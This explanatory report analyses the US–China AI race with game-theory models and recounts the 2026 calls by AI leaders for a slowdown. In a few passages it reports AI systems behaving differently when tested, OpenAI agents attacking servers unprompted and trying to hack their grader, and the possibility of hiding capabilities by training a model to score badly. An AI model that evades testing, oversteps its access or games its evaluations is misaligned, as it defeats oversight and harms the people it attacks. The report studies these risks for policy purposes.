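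When the rival is not racing, a careful United States leads with probability 0.9 and a hasty one with probability 1. When the rival is racing, those probabilities fall to 0.4 and 0.8. The American score is the chance of each safe outcome multiplied by its value.

| | Rival not racing | Rival racing |
|---|---|---|
| Careful United States | 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.3 ≈ 0.88 | 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.3 ≈ 0.52 |
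| Hasty United States | 1 × 0.8 = 0.80 | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 ≈ 0.69 |

Care is better than haste unless the rival is racing. An official who cannot tell should choose care if the chance that the rival is racing is below about 34%.

The answer depends on r, the risk that haste leads to catastrophe. Against a racing rival, care scores 0.38 + 0.18(1 − r) and haste scores 0.86(1 − r). The two are equal when r is about 44%. Above that, care scores higher even though the rival is racing, because a hasty victory would so often end in catastrophe. Against a rival that is not racing, care scores higher once r passes about 12%.

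| Risk of catastrophe from haste | Best choice if the rival is not racing | Best choice if the rival is racing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 12% | Haste | Haste |
| 12–44% | Care | Haste |
| Above 44% | Care | Care |

With these numbers, what China intends affects the decision only in the middle row.

The scores favour the race argument in one respect. Losing the lead safely lowers the score by 0.7, while going from a safe Chinese lead to a catastrophe lowers it by only another 0.3. Many people would consider human extinction far worse than that. If catastrophe scored below about −2.7, care would score higher than haste against a racing rival even at the original 20% risk. This is true even though care would reduce the overall chance of catastrophe only from 20% to 14%, since the hasty rival might still win.

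### How dangerous is haste?

Nobody has measured how much danger haste adds. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) puts the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%, based on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, at least 38% saw a 10% or greater chance of a disaster on the scale of extinction. But the surveys covered AI in general. A government deciding whether to slow down needs to know how much more dangerous hasty development is than careful development. The difference could be small if making AI safe is easy, or if it is so hard that extra time would not help.

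Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. Supporters of racing reply that progress in safety depends on having powerful models to study, and that such models may soon do much of the safety research. If they are right, slowing AI development would slow safety research too.

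That reply is weaker for dangers that researchers cannot solve alone. Better models do not by themselves produce laws, treaties or a public that has had time to consider what it wants. Extra testing time may also help less than it seems because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, the most advanced models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently. A slowdown used only to run more of today's tests might therefore reduce the risk by much less than the worked example's fall from 20% to 5%.

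### What a race does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete, each with a capability c drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the "enmity" between them. In the worked example, a safe rival lead is worth 0.3, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.7.

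If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or 1 if that is lower, where e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams. With two teams, an enmity of 0.7 and μ set to 1, safety is about 0.71 and the chance of disaster is 29%. Adding a third team raises that chance to 52%. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is zero, because neither team gains enough from winning to accept any risk.

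Letting both teams see each other's capabilities can make disaster more likely. With an enmity of 0.7, it raises the chance from 29% to 54%. A leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead, while one with a large lead can be careful without falling behind. Better measurements of the gap between American and Chinese models could therefore encourage recklessness if they showed that the gap was small.

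Every team in this model wants to win, so the model is good evidence of what rivalry could do to safety, but not of whether the United States has a rival of this kind. The low-enmity cases are also encouraging for a race among American companies, whose leaders presumably do not think a competitor's safe success would be almost as bad as a disaster.

### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

People who think an AI race is inevitable often compare it to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. The main alternative is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does too, and races only if it expects the other to race. An agreement is much easier to keep in a trust dilemma because neither side gains by breaking it while the other complies.

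Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, show that either can occur. The first country to build AGI gets A and the second gets B. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A country that does not accelerate has a chance x, below one half, of beating one that does. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

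(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a game with a stable option of mutual restraint if the cost is greater. For example, if A is 1, B is 0.3 and x is 0.2, the dividing line is a cost of 0.21.

In every version of RAND's model, a country wants to accelerate if it expects its rival to. This is because RAND's researchers assume that once one country accelerates, both face the full danger even if the careful one wins, so being careful against a racing rival makes neither safer. In the worked example, a careful winner is safer than a hasty one, so care can be worthwhile even then. Which assumption is more realistic depends on the type of danger. A careful American winner might avoid losing control of its own system, but it could not remove the risk of war that a rival's haste had created.

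RAND also considers a race that lasts many rounds. Restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI appears closer, because both countries have less time left to benefit from ordinary AI and to punish cheating. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), suggests that accumulating risks could create conditions for cooperation.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, most directly addresses the case of a rival that is not racing. It assigns a value of 0 to building nothing, W to winning and a negative number D to catastrophe. If the rival builds nothing, building is worse than doing the same when the risk of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + |D|). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10%. The formula omits the harm of losing because a country cannot lose to a rival that builds nothing.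 Fear of a Chinese victory therefore does not justify breaking a mutual pause, though it is a reason to verify that China is pausing.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side and racing alone is worth 4, though only the order of the numbers matters. They lower the value of racing alone to 3, because being first might not bring dominance, and then raise mutual restraint to 5, because cooperation has benefits of its own. Without that last step, a country facing a restrained rival would do equally well by racing or holding back, so their conclusion depends heavily on cooperation having those benefits.

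In the worked example, the outcomes fall in the same order as in the final table: mutual care (0.88), American haste alone (0.80), mutual haste (0.69) and American care alone (0.52). If the risk from haste is below 12%, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma for the United States. China might value the outcomes differently and so be playing a different game.

### Do the reasons for racing also make it dangerous?

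In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that this advantage is what would make a race so dangerous.

A nuclear-armed rival that expected an American AI system to take away its ability to retaliate would have reason to attack American data centres before the system was ready. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways the United States could avoid this risk. The rival might not understand what was at stake, but then it would not be racing. The United States might hide its progress, but that would be hard with such a large project. Or the rival might think it could still win, in which case the race would be close and leave no spare time for safety.

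Rendall and colleagues are less sure that such an attack would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and going to war with a nuclear power over research that seems harmless would be an extraordinary step. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would become more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. The worked example leaves out war, so it overstates the case for haste.

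To gain an advantage large enough to defeat every other military, a country would probably need its AI to improve very quickly, since slower progress would give other countries time to respond. People would be most likely to lose control of AI during such rapid improvement. A system that could overpower foreign armies could also help whoever controlled it overpower American institutions, so even a safe American lead might not benefit most Americans.

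Someone could reject this argument by denying that being first would be decisive, and there are good reasons to doubt that it would be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a country might need to be many steps ahead rather than one, and that spies could steal a leading model before its owner got that far. But if a small lead is not decisive, there is much less reason to take large risks to keep it.

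Katzke and Futerman also show that a rational government might build superintelligence despite a terrible risk. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds, and that there is a 20% chance China will build if the United States does not. If the government considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it builds. It would decide the other way if the chance of China building fell below 10%, so evidence about Chinese intentions could change the decision of a government that reasoned this way.

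### Could China overtake without racing?

If the United States slowed down, China could overtake it just by continuing to improve at today's pace. If Chinese models are six months behind, they would catch up in 12 months if American companies halved their pace, or six months if those companies stopped. With a gap of four to eight months, half speed would give China the lead after eight to 16 months.

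These figures probably overstate how quickly China would catch up if the United States slowed down, because Chinese companies would have fewer new American models to learn from. Even if Chinese models matched American ones on today's tests, reaching superintelligence may require far more compute than China has.

The objection is still serious against a long American halt that continues whatever China does. In the worked example, if the rival is not racing, being careful is better than rushing only while the United States keeps at least a 77% chance of leading. A moderate slowdown or a pause that ends when China comes close might meet that condition, but a permanent one-sided halt probably would not.

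A rival might also start racing because it saw the leader slow down. Roussel and colleagues include this case in their model, in which each country either races or pauses. Suppose the winner takes everything, racing carries their 15% risk, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries made the same choice. By their formulas, the leader's chance of winning falls to 62% if it pauses and the follower races.

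The leader should pause anyway if catastrophe is more than about 1.4 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Pausing cuts the overall risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 6%, which is then worth more to the leader than the lost chance of winning. The follower has much less to lose by racing, so it pauses only if catastrophe is more than about 3.6 times as bad. Between those values, the leader pauses and the follower races.

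Two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The group's model supports careful development better than it supports a prohibition, because a country that pauses in the model can still win the race, while one that truly stopped could not.

### What if China changed its mind?

If the United States gave up its lead, it might need years to rebuild it, while Beijing could decide to race in a single meeting. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a related argument in 2024, in a passage that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes. He thought that once both governments took AI seriously enough to want a safety treaty, they would also see that supremacy was at stake, and he thought "breakout" from the treaty would be too easy. *Qiushi*'s warning of an intelligence explosion suggests that some people in Beijing may already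 take AI that seriously.

The post also quotes Hunter Ash, who argues that countries could not rely on deterrence as they do with nuclear weapons. A country can answer a nuclear attack with weapons it already has, but it could not build superintelligence in time to answer a rival's.

Even so, the United States could slow down and still be protected if rivals later decided to race, as long as its lead was longer than the time it needed to notice the change and return to full speed. With a six-month lead, it could take two months to notice and one to return to full speed, and still have three months to spare. But if the slowdown had already cut its lead to two months, that would be too short.

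The United States could restart faster if it limited only the training of more powerful models, kept its researchers together and continued to build data centres. China would also need time to bring its scattered chips together, and outsiders would probably notice. Katzke and Futerman argue that monitoring would not have to be perfect, since neither side in a trust dilemma wants to cheat unless it thinks the other is cheating. But they acknowledge that monitoring would become harder if developers learned to train superintelligence in many scattered data centres or with far fewer chips. A sudden improvement in software is therefore the most worrying case, because China could change its aim and its speed before anyone outside knew.

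### Can a lead be spent on safety?

Some people who fear a catastrophe want the United States to hurry now so that it can slow down later. Aschenbrenner wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He argued that the United States could give up part of that lead to do safety work during an intelligence explosion, then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Dario Amodei made a similar case for his proposed entente of democracies.

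The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports part of this. When teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's level of safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, so a leader with a larger lead takes more care. A month of safety work may also achieve more just before superintelligence than it does today, because researchers would have more powerful systems to study and use in their work.

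A lead in AI makes people safer only if whoever holds it slows down. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would, since the Trump administration has sought dominance in AI and shown little concern about controlling superintelligence. They also question whether China would wait peacefully while the United States gained the power to dictate terms. Companies might find it just as hard to stop at the most profitable moment in their history. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that tests for dangerous abilities are of little use if the developer will not stop when a model fails them.

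The argument is therefore more about when to slow down than whether to. If China is racing, there is a case for keeping the lead until slowing down would do the most good. If China is not racing, the United States already has a lead that it can use to slow down, and it gains little by rushing to the most dangerous stage. Even then, it makes sense to protect the lead through chip controls and better security, which do not require American developers to take more risks. Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026 suggests he thought some of the slowing down could no longer wait.

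### Could racing create the rival it fears?

If the United States races, China could decide to race too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race against a rival that will race regardless, a case they consider unrealistic because each country's choice affects the other's. An American race gives Chinese leaders more reason to fear domination and less reason to believe that restraint is possible. Rendall and colleagues likewise think that China could feel forced into a race it has not yet begun.

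In the worked example, if American haste always led the rival to race, haste would score 0.69 instead of 0.80. Care would then be better unless the chance that the rival would race anyway was above about 54%. That threshold was 34% when American choices had no effect on the rival.

Some signs of a calmer relationship are already fading. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no race was under way, partly because researchers still moved freely between countries. China has since restricted foreign travel by leading AI staff, which may be a response to American companies hiring them, an early sign of a race, or both.

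Slowing down could also encourage a rival to race. In the example based on Roussel and colleagues' model, a follower that races has a 12% chance of winning if the leader also races and a 38% chance if the leader pauses. If the United States slowed down, a Chinese government that mainly wanted to dominate would have more reason to race, while one that mainly feared American domination would have less.

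China's push to make its own chips after the American export controls looks more like the behaviour of the first kind of government, but chips have many uses besides a race. The ambitions of Alibaba and DeepSeek do not obviously depend on fear of the United States. American restraint is therefore more likely to calm Beijing than to change Chinese companies' plans, and it would be safer if Washington could check what both the government and the companies were doing.

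### Which steps depend on Chinese intentions?

Whether the United States would lose its lead by slowing down depends most on China's aims, but also on its chips and skill. Even if China wanted to race, it might be unable to keep up. It might also overtake the United States without trying to race, if the United States stopped for long enough.

The value of being first depends on what Beijing would do with a lead, which is a separate question from whether it is racing for one. A government could reach superintelligence almost by accident and use it to dominate others, or race to it out of fear and then leave them alone. Evidence that China is not racing therefore does not show that a Chinese lead would be harmless.

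Rushing AI development carries the same technical danger whatever China intends, because China's intentions don't affect how well American companies can control their models. Those intentions may, however, change how much danger is worth accepting.

Some policies make sense whether or not China is racing. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing safety methods with rivals, as the United States did during the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should focus on avoiding strategic disaster, including by preparing for rivals' AI-enabled weapons, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down.

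If nobody can control superintelligence, it matters little who builds it first. In the worked example, a careful winner and a hasty one would both score 0, so the United States would gain nothing by beating China. American restraint would still be enough only if China did not intend to build superintelligence either, because a Chinese system that escaped control would harm Americans too. The United States would therefore have a reason to seek an agreement that neither country build it, but not to build it first.

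## What happened when American AI leaders called for a slowdown in 2026?

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the AI industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed the same day. The Trump administration refused, partly because it wanted to stay ahead of China. Chinese officials and state media were hostile because Amodei also wanted to keep American chips from China. Later that month Washington and Beijing took steps towards a hotline for AI incidents, which would not limit how fast either country developed AI.

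### What Amodei proposed

The essay came at the end of a tense week. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) recounts that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that the leading laboratories were not acting responsibly.

Amodei had called AI an existential risk in January. But he thought slowing down was impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back, according to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face's servers. They attacked targets without being told to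 and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
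2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei used "pacing" to mean giving companies time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it, not halting training. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He had seen little use for a pause when others first proposed one in 2023, because models were then too weak to show the behaviour researchers needed to study.

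Amodei also wanted to slow China down. He asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). He asked for action against smuggling, Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, and distillation. He predicted that these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years" (quoted in Global Times, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026).

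### Why he combined a slowdown with chip limits

Amodei thought a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world, so he wanted a slowdown that would not let China get ahead. The American lead was too short for the delay he had in mind, since Chinese companies could erase it in as little as eight months if American ones worked at half speed. The United States could not slow down for long unless it held China back or persuaded China to slow down too.

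Chip limits are meant to hold China back. Anthropic had hoped they would create a lead of 12 to 24 months, which matches the extra year or two that Amodei wanted.

However, chip limits work slowly. They stop China from adding computing power but do not remove the chips it already has, and Amodei feared a dangerous swarm within six to 12 months. A slowdown in that period would have to rely on little more than the lead the United States already has. The limits might allow more time for a later slowdown, but they could do much less for one that began in 2026.

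Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but thought Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he had demonstrated it. Bauschard asked which capabilities the lead would cover, how long it would last and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. He also pointed out a tension in the plan, since there is less reason to assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

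### Support within the industry

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and said his company would match Anthropic's commitment. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, also agreed. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among those who agreed. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, had spoken against slowing down two days before the essay appeared.

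Employees had asked for something similar earlier. *Trump calls the people asking to slow AI down a negative force* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 1,134 people at AI laboratories signed a letter in July asking the government to build the means to pace development. The week before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief scientist also said that no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed.

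The companies could let in evaluators on their own authority, but agreeing on a common pace was legally risky. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and a promise to develop better models more slowly could look like one. Amodei therefore asked Washington for an antitrust waiver, which meant the administration could obstruct an agreement on pace by doing nothing.

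### Why American officials refused

#### Appeals to China

On 13 September Trump said that the United States led China and that he wanted to keep that lead. Two days later, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that laboratories should be accountable for what they created but that staying ahead of China was important, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026).

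Johnson rejected a moratorium, which would stop development, but Amodei had proposed only slowing it, along with measures to keep China behind. A more relevant objection would have been that those measures would fail, or that American companies would slow down before the measures began to work. Amodei recognised part of this problem when he told CBS that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down.

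Bessent's position was closer to Amodei's than it sounded, because both men wanted the government to hold AI companies accountable and still wanted those companies to lead. They disagreed on whether the companies also had to slow down.

#### Other objections

Trump also doubted the danger. He accepted that guardrails were possible but said "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". He had dismissed fears of extinction on 10 September, before the essay appeared. Someone who thinks the warnings are false has no reason to slow down, whatever China is doing. Johnson thought AI companies could regulate themselves, which was also a reason that did not depend on China.

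In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition made AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry police itself. Karpf noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

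Anthropic could gain if everyone slowed down while it was ahead. Other critics called the warning a marketing ploy, which is harder to believe. The Associated Press reported in a 14 September headline that AI stocks had plunged after the calls for a slowdown, which was bad for Anthropic because it was about to list its own shares. Opening its offices to outside evaluators also exposes Anthropic to criticism it could have avoided. These disadvantages suggest that Amodei's concern is sincere, but they do not make him the right person to decide how fast the industry should go.

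### How Beijing responded

On 14 September, Castillo and Chan (2026) reported the Chinese foreign ministry's response in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that all parties should work together and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance. In his reported remarks, Guo neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown.

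Stan reported that the commerce ministry had called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. The ministry had used almost the same words on 9 September, three days before the essay appeared. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) shows that it was answering American accusations about distillation, which it called a common practice. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Its statement shows what Beijing thought of one measure in the plan, but not how the ministry received Amodei's call to slow down.

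State media objected more strongly. A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, packed with measures to contain China. The newspaper also interviewed several Chinese specialists:

- Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, thought it contradictory to admit that global pacing needed China's cooperation while trying to hold China back.
- Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from Chinese open-source competitors.
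- Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said that describing AI as decisive for national security turned an AI company into "strategic infrastructure" and raised its value.

Two days later Qi quoted the telecoms specialist Ma Jihua, who thought American officials and companies were pursuing the same goal by different means. Ma also thought no company would really slow down, because each wanted the others to slow down while it kept going.

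The comments about commercial motives closely resemble the American criticism, and Global Times quoted Palihapitiya and other Western critics in support. But Global Times is a state newspaper and chose which experts to quote, so their agreement is weak evidence of how Chinese specialists in general saw the plan. Beijing had also raised its own concerns about AI safety. The head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, and in November the party journal *Qiushi* warned that AI might escape human control.

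#### Why the combination was hard to accept

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to the necessary compute. The restrictions would pose a practical problem as well as a diplomatic one, because Chinese developers would need computing power to test their models thoroughly and study how they fail. With fewer chips, they would have to choose between safety research and keeping up.

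Beijing would also have to trust the United States more as the American lead grew. If chip limits doubled that lead during a joint slowdown and Washington then abandoned the agreement, China would be much worse off than before. Amodei had said openly that he wanted a wider lead, so Chinese officials did not have to guess at this motive.

The strongest reply to Beijing is that Washington cannot rely on a promise it cannot check. Until it can check, chip limits protect Americans if China continues at full speed. A compromise would be to relax the limits in return for inspections. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) restated the third step as coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". That would leave Washington unable to offer chips as a reward. Such an offer might have achieved little anyway, since Beijing had repeatedly held back chips that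 Washington was willing to sell.

### The talks between Trump and Xi

The US and Chinese governments were already discussing AI before Amodei's essay, so the essay did not prompt their agreement to hold a dialogue. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May, when MLex reported that they had revived talks on AI security but left chip controls aside. On 9 September, China's commerce ministry said the two leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

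Bessent had said in May that the two countries could establish a protocol for AI safety only because the United States was ahead. Washington may have been willing to talk because it felt secure in its lead. That lead explains China's willingness less convincingly, because Xi had his own reasons for promoting a global framework for AI governance. The plans for talks also continued after the release of Kimi K3 in July, which persuaded some Americans that the lead had nearly gone. Chinese commentators instead credited their own country's AI partnerships, but there is little evidence for either explanation.

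Xi came to the United States for a state visit in September, with a meeting planned for the 24th. Shultz (2026) noted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* that Altman was reportedly joining the state dinner. Shultz was glad it was not Amodei, who had just told CBS that he had "a hawkish position on China".

According to Amodei's later summary, a White House fact sheet on the visit described steps to set up an incident reporting hotline with China and to encourage further cooperation. He welcomed both. The fact sheet's title called the visit progress towards a "fair and reciprocal relationship", while China's commerce ministry had offered talks based on "equality, mutual benefit and win-win cooperation". Both phrases come from the language of trade, and neither government was promising to restrain its own companies.

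A hotline could still be valuable. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese network without orders, as OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate attack. A quick warning could prevent retaliation and help the victims shut the agents out. Neither country would have to reveal how its models worked or accept limits on building them, which probably made this much easier to agree on than a slowdown. But the hotline would help only after something had gone wrong, and only if the country responsible noticed and admitted it.

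The United States and China did not move quickly towards joint limits after that. In October, when Trump announced his voluntary accord with technology companies, The Star reported that he had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety. Trump later left for Asia to meet Xi again, but on 30 November Amodei still credited the White House only with the steps from September.

### The November proposals

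That day Amodei set out five principles for American legislation:

- risk assessments
- testing and audits
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- pacing of the frontier

He noted that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had encouraged industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The administration had therefore moved towards his first step within weeks of rejecting a slowdown. He still opposed stopping or pausing AI development, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

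Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman published their own proposal the same day. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that under the proposal, laboratories would agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before its models could pass each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

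OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text. A tester shows the model a passage and records the probability p that it gives to each word that actually comes next. For N words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p)

A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would score lower. Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that does not depend on a developer's choice of tasks.

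Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought limiting perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company could then stay within the limit while building more dangerous agents.

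*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) called for much more than either company did. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. He thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so it would probably require an agreement with China. He argued that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible to gain time and show Beijing that it was serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he thought the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing.

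Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how hard it is to make superintelligence safe. If an extra year or two is enough, the United States might gain that time by itself, provided chip limits eventually lengthen its lead. If the work takes a decade, no plausible American lead is long enough.

### What an agreement would ask of China

A joint slowdown could limit either the rate of progress or the level that models may reach. An equal limit on the rate would preserve the American lead. A common ceiling on the level would let Chinese companies catch up while American ones waited. Beijing would therefore probably prefer a ceiling, and Washington a limit on the rate. Limits like Altman and Brockman's could be a compromise, because those behind could catch up at each level, but a leader with good safeguards could move on to the next.

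Under either arrangement, Beijing would have to declare its large computing clusters, including those its companies rent abroad. It would have to hold back companies that want to go faster, which it could do through its powers over licences, listings and chips. It would also have to limit the use of AI to automate AI research. Alibaba has already advertised such automation as an achievement.

Open-weight models would make a limit on training easy to evade, because anyone with enough chips can continue training a model once a company has published it. China would probably have to stop its companies from publishing their most capable models, although its support for open-source AI has won it users and goodwill abroad. American companies that publish their models would have to accept the same rule.

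The United States would have to accept limits and inspections too. Its companies have most of the world's computing power and may have stronger models they have not released, so Beijing would have at least as much reason as Washington to worry about cheating.

### Could each side check the other?

No single method would be enough, but several could work together.

| What inspectors need to know | How they could check | Main weakness |
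|---|---|---|
| How many AI chips a country has | Sales records, customs data and counts inside data centres | Smuggled chips leave few records |
| Where the large clusters are | Satellite images and electricity use | Neither shows what the computers are doing |
| Whether a cluster is training a forbidden model | Inspectors on site, or logs of how the chips are used | Inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets |
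| How capable the best model is | Common tests that outsiders run | A developer could hide its best model or train it to score badly |
| Whether researchers have found a much better method | Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | A few people could keep an important idea secret |

The first problem is already serious. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of smuggled computing power differ by about three-quarters of what OpenAI uses. If China declared its chips, American officials could not tell from trade records alone whether it had left out enough chips to supply a frontier laboratory.

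Export controls make verification harder in one way, because buyers who cannot get chips legally have a reason to hide them. Chips that Nvidia sells under licence are easier to trace. But more sales would also give China more computing power to use if it broke the agreement, so easier verification alone is a weak reason to sell.

Embedded evaluators, the first step of Amodei's plan, could help with the third and fourth problems in the table. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. But those supervisors answer to the bank's own country, and Chinese officials would have little reason to trust an American organisation's report on Anthropic. Inspectors from neutral countries might be more acceptable, and a group of about 20 governments had asked in September for an institution that could help verify compliance. Anthropic and DeepSeek would both still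 be reluctant to show these inspectors how they train their models.

The two governments could begin with what is easiest to verify, by declaring their largest data centres and allowing a few visits, which would reveal little about their models. They could wait to limit the biggest training runs until both trusted the counts. These steps would not stop a company that discovered how to build superintelligence with far fewer chips. An agreement would depend on insiders being willing to report what they knew to guard against that.

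### Did fear of China decide the outcome?

Between January and September, Amodei changed his mind about slowing down, although China's models had drawn closer by some measures and Beijing had not promised restraint. His view of the danger from AI had changed. China influenced the terms of his proposal, including the chip limits, more than his decision to make it. Officials who share his fear of China can therefore favour a slowdown if they also share his view of the risk.

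Trump would probably have refused even without a Chinese rival, because he did not believe the warnings and generally disliked regulation. But China may have mattered more here than in earlier disputes over AI rules. Leading companies had often opposed those rules, so officials who refused them could say they were protecting American industry. This time several of the companies asked for limits, so the need to beat China was the main argument left for anyone who wanted to refuse without dismissing the danger altogether.

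The refusals also show that the race argument no longer depends on the companies that once promoted it. OpenAI had invoked China throughout its 2025 proposals for the AI Action Plan. When Altman endorsed a slower pace in 2026, Trump, Johnson and Bessent kept using the argument, so they were not just repeating what OpenAI wanted them to say. They may have believed it all along or found it useful for their own reasons.
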